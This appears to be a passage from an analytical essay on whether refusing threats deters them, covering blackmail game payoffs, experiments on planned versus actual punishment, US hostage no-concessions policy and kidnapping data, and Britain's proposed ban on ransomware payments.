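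To choose the right probability, the target has to know how much the threatener loses when it refuses. If it assumes a loss of 50 and the true loss is 5, each threat still earns him 7.5 on average. To deter him, it would have to refuse more than two thirds of the time, and its average loss to a threatener who ignored its policy would rise to about 70. Deterrence is also weak when the probability of refusal is just above the threshold, because a threatener who stays committed loses almost nothing on average. And if the random draw comes up "refuse" after a threat has arrived, the target must still give up 90 for no future benefit. A threatener who expects it to ignore the draw and pay will not be deterred.

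### Threats and hard bargains

A target that refused every unwelcome demand could hardly buy or sell anything, so it needs a way to tell threats from hard bargaining. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort from you, whereas a successful bargain does not encourage anyone to harm you.

The target could compare the outcome of refusing with what would have happened if the other party had never approached it. Suppose a car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $12,000 to a buyer, and the owner will not take less than $11,500. If the buyer refuses, he is no worse off than if they had never met. A blackmailer's target who refuses is 100 worse off than if the blackmailer had never written. Alternatively, the target could ask whether the other party would do what it says anyway, which would make its statement what Schelling called a warning.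 A bank that repossesses the house of a borrower who has stopped paying gets some of its money back, so it would do this even if it knew that no borrower would ever respond to the prospect of losing a house.

These tests sometimes disagree. If the car's owner turns down an offer of $11,000, she gives up a gain of $3,000 in the hope of another $500. She has no other reason to refuse, but she leaves the buyer no worse off than he was before. Robbers who demand half of a village's wheat, when they could kill the farmers and take it all, leave the farmers far worse off than if the robbers had never come. But the robbers would profit by carrying out the threat, so a policy of refusal would not deter them.

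People may also disagree about the starting point for the comparison. Gauthier's two farmers had always shared the upkeep of their lane. If sharing is the starting point, the further farmer harms his neighbour by proposing to stop. If the starting point is instead that each farmer may spend his time as he likes, the nearer one makes a threat by saying he will let the lane decay. So each farmer could see himself as resisting a threat.

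A threatener can also change his own incentives to make a threat look like a warning. Before writing to his target, he might sign a contract to pay a third party 60 if the target refuses and he doesn't carry out the threat. Carrying it out costs 50, so after a refusal he would have a reason to go ahead. But he signed the contract only because he expected it to make people pay. If targets refuse anyone who has done this, he has no reason to sign. To apply this policy, targets must care about how the threatener got his present incentives, which Kokotajlo's consequentialists ignore.

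A driver swerves to avoid a falling rock, because rocks do not fall in order to make drivers swerve. She may want to respond differently to a driver who threw out his steering wheel because he expected her to give way. But it may be hard to discover whether he did that or lost control by accident. If she cannot tell, she has to estimate how many of the drivers she meets would have responded to her policy. With the payoffs of the blackmail game, never swerving beats always swerving only if more than nine in ten would have responded.

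## What experiments and ransom policies show

A policy of refusing threats is worth having only if it deters enough threateners, and it will deter them only if they expect the agent to keep it. Laboratory experiments provide some evidence about whether people do what they planned after someone wrongs them. To find out whether refusal deters threats, researchers have studied records of kidnappings and, more recently, of extortion by hackers.

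### Planned and actual punishment

Economists use two methods to study how people respond to an offence in a game played for money. With the direct-response method, a subject sees what the other player has done and then chooses a response. With the strategy method, she decides beforehand how to respond to each move the other player could make, and her decision for the actual move takes effect automatically. Standard game theory predicts the same choices under both methods. If people tend to plan retaliation but decide against it after the offence, they should punish more under the strategy method.

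*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) reviews twenty-nine comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine had mixed results. Many of these studies concerned bidding, sharing or cooperation. Five allowed a comparison of how often people punished someone or rejected an unfair offer, and in all five people did so more often when they decided after the offence than when they decided in advance. The table gives the rates from four of these five.

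| Response | Fixed in advance | Chosen after the offence |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing an unfavourable choice after a misleading message | 28% | 56% |
| Punishing an unfavourable choice after an honest message | 12% | 27% |
| Punishing a selfish choice when punishment was cheap | 0% | 42% |
| Rejecting an unequal offer | 30% | 44% |
| Rejecting an offer of 2 out of 10 | 61% | 100% |

In the fifth study, subjects who had cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma punished defectors nearly twice as heavily when they responded directly.

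The largest gap between what subjects planned and what they did comes from an experiment by Brosig and colleagues. After a selfish move by the first player, the second could give up 2 of her 7 units to take 14 from the first. Nobody planned to do this, but 42 per cent of those who faced an actual selfish move did it. When the same punishment meant giving up all 7 units, subjects rarely chose it, either when planning or when facing an actual selfish move.

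If the method made no difference, the chance that all five studies would show more punishment after the offence would be one in thirty-two. Brandts and Charness caution that five studies are too few for a firm conclusion, and that journals may be more willing to publish comparisons of the two methods that find a difference. The figures for offers of 2 out of 10 are particularly uncertain, because the survey had no data to test them and overall acceptance rates hardly differed.

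Kavka and Lewis discussed an agent who intends to retaliate and then sees no reason to. Many of these subjects did the reverse, punishing when they would not have planned to. Anger may have given them a motive they did not foresee, which would make it more plausible that, as Lewis suggested, a defender could rely on the enemy fearing its rage. But the punishments were cheap, and the subjects who would have had to give up all their money mostly held back. The defender in the worked example, by contrast, loses 10 in the attack and a further 90 by retaliating.

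The strategy method also differs from a real deterrent policy because the other player usually moves without knowing what the subject has planned. The plan therefore cannot deter him, and a subject who cares only about money has no reason to plan a costly punishment. A theoretical paper, *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method*, argues that the strategy method is strategically equivalent to having subjects respond to actual moves when the payoffs in one are an affine transformation of those in the other, meaning that they differ only in scale and starting point. Someone who enjoys punishing a person who has actually cheated her may get no such enjoyment from filling in a form about a cheat who may never appear, in which case her payoffs would differ between the two methods even if the money were the same.

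People may also do more than they planned when someone trusts them. In a game studied by Casari and Cason, the first player could keep 10 units or pass them on. If the first player passed them on, the second player received 50 and could return some. Second players returned an average of 12.6 units when they chose after the first player had moved, and 7.4 when they decided in advance. They had not promised to return anything, so this is evidence of gratitude or fairness, not promise-keeping.

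### Plans that people could still change

Most subjects who used the strategy method could not go back on their decisions, because the experimenter carried them out. A few studies in Brandts and Charness's survey let subjects reconsider.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Armentier asked responders to set the lowest offer they would accept, then let them revise it after seeing the offer. A revision had only an even chance of taking effect, so they had reason to choose the original minimum carefully. Over sixty rounds, they revised it 5.9 per cent of the time, most often when the offer was just below it. Presumably they did not want to lose an offer worth nearly as much as they had asked for. The 5.9 per cent probably understates how often people relent, because it includes rounds in which the offer met the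 minimum and they had no reason to revise it.

Offerman and colleagues tested something closer to a deterrent policy. They recommended to some subjects that they cooperate until somebody failed to, and then stop cooperating as a punishment. Each subject submitted a strategy and made an actual choice. Among subjects who received the recommendation, eight of thirty choices conflicted with the submitted strategy, compared with three of thirty-one among those who did not. Typically, a subject whose choice conflicted had adopted the recommended strategy but then cooperated when it called for punishment. The numbers are small, and people may drop a strategy an experimenter suggested more easily than one of their own.

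How a game is presented also affects whether players rely on threats. Schotter and colleagues presented a simple two-stage game with a non-credible threat either as a table of results or as a tree of successive moves. Subjects were much more likely to use or fear the threat when they saw the table. The tree makes it easier to notice that the threatener would have to act after the threat had failed. The effect shrank or disappeared in more complicated games.

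The experiments therefore show that people depart from their plans in both directions. They punish more than they planned when an offence angers them and punishment is cheap, but some who had chosen a punishing strategy relent when they have to apply it. None of the experiments involved losses like those in a kidnapping or an invasion.

### An American refusal that gave way

The United States government has declared since 1973 that it will not make concessions to terrorists who hold hostages. In March of that year, the group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Answering a reporter at a press conference, President Nixon said that his government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official within hours. Jenkins's review for the RAND Corporation,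 *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), describes how Nixon's answer became general policy. Jenkins had studied hostage-taking for RAND since the early 1970s and had also advised on ransom negotiations.

In 1985, according to the national security website War on the Rocks, President Reagan declared that "America will never make concessions to terrorists" because doing so would only invite more terrorism. But his administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the deal mentioned at the start, and in return Iran was to use its influence with the groups holding Americans in Lebanon. The terms did not include the kidnappers' own demand, the release of comrades imprisoned in Kuwait. As the arms arrived, the kidnappers released hostages one at a time, but they also seized more people. Jenkins compares these new captives to a bank account that the kidnappers could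 draw on. The press exposed the deal in late 1986, and the scandal grew when it emerged that the administration had used the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua despite a congressional ban.

Jenkins observes that political leaders in a hostage crisis must not look callous or craven. When the United States made a secret concession over hostages in Lebanon, secrecy could preserve its reputation only among people who had no part in the deal. Iran knew the terms from the start, and the groups it influenced were able to take more hostages.

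Governments can also let someone else concede. In 1985, hijackers forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon and demanded the release of more than 700 prisoners held by Israel. Israel freed some of them during the negotiations, while denying any connection with the hijacking, and freed 700 more after the last hostages were safe. The only direct concession the United States made was a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon. The US government has also allowed families and companies to pay ransoms, although it discourages this.

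This makes it hard to say how often the government has kept its policy. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, used data in which kidnappers won concessions in 23.1 per cent of cases involving Americans from 1978 to 2000 and 10.7 per cent from 2001 to 2013. They took the drop as a sign that the United States had become more faithful to its policy. According to Jenkins, the earlier figure may include concessions by other governments as well as the secret ones over Lebanon.

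### Whether refusal reduces kidnapping

Jenkins found little evidence that the American policy had reduced kidnappings. A University of Maryland database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with one year's data missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The totals rise and fall with the conflicts in Latin America and the Middle East and show no clear effect of the policy. The database also lists 149 cases involving Britons, whose government also refuses concessions. It lists 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans, and both of their governments reportedly pay.

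He suggests that kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may not care. Many want publicity, a shield against bombing, or concessions from some other government, and criminals who expect a family to pay have no reason to care what the US government will do. In the best-known refusal of the early 1970s, Uruguay would not release 150 prisoners in exchange for Dan Mitrione, an American adviser. The Tupamaro guerrillas killed him and went on taking hostages.

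As Brazil made concessions to kidnappers, their demands grew. It freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was abducted that December. But by the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in both Brazil and Uruguay. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the suppression of the groups responsible, by methods he does not endorse. He thinks that catching kidnappers reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions does.

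Brandt and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about refusal. They modelled kidnappings as occurring at an average monthly rate that can shift at particular dates, and estimated how that rate responded to kidnappers' earlier successes. They compared three groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly make concessions. Depending on the group, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013. *Hostage taking*, an earlier study by Brandt and Sandler (2009), also found that past concessions affected later kidnappings more than any other factor it examined.

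These results can be consistent with Jenkins's figures because the two studies measured different things. Jenkins looked for a fall in the number of kidnappings, or for fewer hostages from countries that refuse. Brandt and colleagues estimated how many more kidnappings there would have been after concessions. Kidnappings of Americans could rise because of a war in Iraq and still be less frequent than they would have been if Washington had paid. Jenkins thought the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping was stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. But for an agent choosing between the two policies, evidence that conceding brings more threats than refusing is also evidence that refusing brings fewer.

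The statistical study also has weaknesses. Governments do not make concessions at random, and a kidnapping group that is growing stronger may win more concessions and take more hostages even if the concessions do not cause the later kidnappings. The policies the study compares overlap in practice. Kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 per cent of the later American cases and in only 23.8 per cent of cases from the ten conceding countries. Eight of those countries are in the European Union group too, so the two groups' results are not independent. Jenkins points out that kidnappers often seize whoever is available and may not know a victim's nationality until afterwards.

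### Threats that nobody sees

Nobody can observe the threats a policy has prevented, which is the main difficulty with all this evidence. Records cover only the kidnappings that took place, so researchers have to estimate how many others kidnappers considered and abandoned.

Comparing nationalities does not solve this problem, because the number of hostages also depends on how many people from each country are in danger. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, published by the American think tank New America, counts 225 American hostages since 2001, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British, and finds no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. But if 1,000 Americans and 300 French citizens work in a war zone, and kidnappers take twenty of the Americans and twelve of the French, more Americans become hostages even though the French are twice as likely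 to be captured (4 per cent against 2 per cent).

The fates of hostages are also misleading if refusing to pay ransoms affects which kidnappers remain. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Loertscher and Milton, who found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Western ones. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Refusal may partly explain these differences, because a group that gets no ransom has less reason to keep a hostage alive. Jenkins thinks jihadist hatred of the United States was also a major cause.

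A policy of refusing to pay ransoms could raise the proportion of hostages who die and still save lives. Suppose that without the policy 100 people would be kidnapped, 80 by kidnappers who want money and kill 10 per cent of their hostages, and 20 by kidnappers who want publicity and kill 60 per cent. Twenty hostages would die. If refusal prevents 60 of the kidnappings for money and changes nothing else, only 14 hostages die, but they are 35 per cent of the total instead of 20 per cent. Someone who looked only at the death rate among hostages would wrongly conclude that the policy had made captivity more dangerous.

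Secret payments distort the evidence in the other direction. Governments have reason to publicize their refusals and hide their concessions, so kept commitments are easier to count than broken ones. If researchers record a secret payment as a refusal and more kidnappings follow, they will underestimate how well real refusals deter kidnappers.

### What the kidnapping figures imply

The threshold in the worked example requires only the ratio of the refuser's chance of a threat to the yielder's. The separate chances cannot be calculated from the databases, which do not record how many people were at risk. If conceding brings 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings than refusing, a refuser faces roughly 53 to 61 per cent as many as a conceder. The estimates for the longer period put the refuser's share at 64 to 79 per cent of the conceder's.

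In the worked example the ratio was only 4 per cent. At 53 per cent, refusing is the better policy only if the price is more than about half the harm. An agent that would lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing should therefore pay, even when choosing a policy before any threat is made. These ratios are calculated as though past concessions accounted for the whole difference between the two policies, and they may be too high if kidnappers often doubted that the refusers would refuse. Even so, they imply much weaker deterrence than the near-perfect deterrence that Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their blackmail story.

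The death rates in Loertscher and Milton's study allow the same comparison in lives. For every 100 kidnappings in a country that concedes, 12 hostages would die. A country that refuses would suffer 53 to 61 kidnappings, and at a death rate of 47 per cent, 25 to 29 hostages would die. Refusing would then save lives overall only if concessions led to at least another 13 to 17 deaths, for instance by paying for weapons. Jenkins notes that the American government now defends its policy partly by arguing that ransoms finance terrorism.

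The answer changes if refusal accounts for only part of the higher death rate. If the rate under a refusal policy had been 20 per cent, the refusing country would have lost 11 or 12 hostages, about as many as the conceding one. The argument for refusing hostage-takers therefore depends heavily on what they do with the money and on how much refusal itself endangers hostages. None of these studies can separate the effect of refusal from the kidnappers' other motives.

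### Britain's proposed ban on ransomware payments

Ransomware is software that encrypts or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Most of the groups that attack Britain want money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Refusing to pay should therefore deter them more easily than it deters kidnappers who also want publicity. The announcement, dated 3 December 2026, sets out a plan to ban public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, from paying ransoms. The ban would also cover operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs.

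The plan has advanced slowly. The government already barred its own departments from paying ransoms when it opened a consultation on a wider ban in January 2025. Its response that July, the Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), confirmed that it would pursue the ban. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might*, an opinion piece, later noted that the ban was missing from the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans. Ministers now intend to put the ban in the National Security Bill, which was announced in that speech. As of 3 December the ban was not law, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* reported that the government had not given a timetable or explained how it would enforce the ban.

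Such a law could act as one of Schelling's binding devices, like the English penalties for paying off pirates. A hospital could tell an attacker that the law forbade it to pay. But if its managers could not reach patients' records and expected no punishment for paying, they would still have to decide whether to keep their commitment. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, with little apparent effect. He thought such laws might drive negotiations underground, and that prosecuting a victim's family would be difficult.

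The ban might also fail to deter attackers because they do not know whom it covers. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, writes that the government will tell infrastructure operators whether they are covered but, for security reasons, will not publish a definitive list. A government spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban would deter criminals who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. If attackers do not know that an organisation will refuse to pay, it suffers the consequences of refusing without deterring the attack. Hospitals and schools are easier to recognise as covered, although many attackers choose their victims opportunistically.

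The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* included the option of a complete ban, which would avoid this problem within Britain because attackers would not need to know which organisations the law covered. A targeted ban may move attacks to firms that are still allowed to pay. When Argentina's government refused to deal with kidnappers in the 1970s, they similarly turned to companies, whose payments rose from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

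Most ransomware victims already refuse to pay, according to figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, cites these figures, which show that fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid in 2025 and that ransoms totalled about $820 million. The payment rate is only a rough estimate, because nobody knows how many victims never report an attack and Chainalysis sells its services to organisations concerned about such crimes. Zorz also reports that participants in a workshop at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute, doubted that a ban would reduce attacks.

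If the payment rate is roughly right, widespread refusal has not made ransomware unprofitable. In the earlier blackmail game, the threatener stopped gaining once more than one target in six refused. A ransomware group usually loses much less from each refusal than that threatener did. If it gains 10 from each payment and 30 per cent of victims pay, it makes a profit as long as it loses less than about 4.3 from each refusal.

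Suppose the ban covers a fifth of potential victims, who currently pay as often as everyone else, and all of them obey it. If attackers cannot tell who is covered, the share of victims who pay falls from 30 to 24 per cent, and the average income from an attack falls by a fifth. Some attackers might stop, which would help all potential victims. But the covered organisations would be no safer than the rest, and only they would have lost the option of paying.

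The new reporting rules may eventually produce better estimates. Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, so researchers could compare attacks on organisations covered by the ban with attacks on others, before and after it took effect. They would still have to separate the ban's effects from other measures, including the £154 million that the latest Budget allocated to cyber defence. If attacks on hospitals fell, criminals might have stopped expecting hospitals to pay, or hospitals might have become harder to break into.
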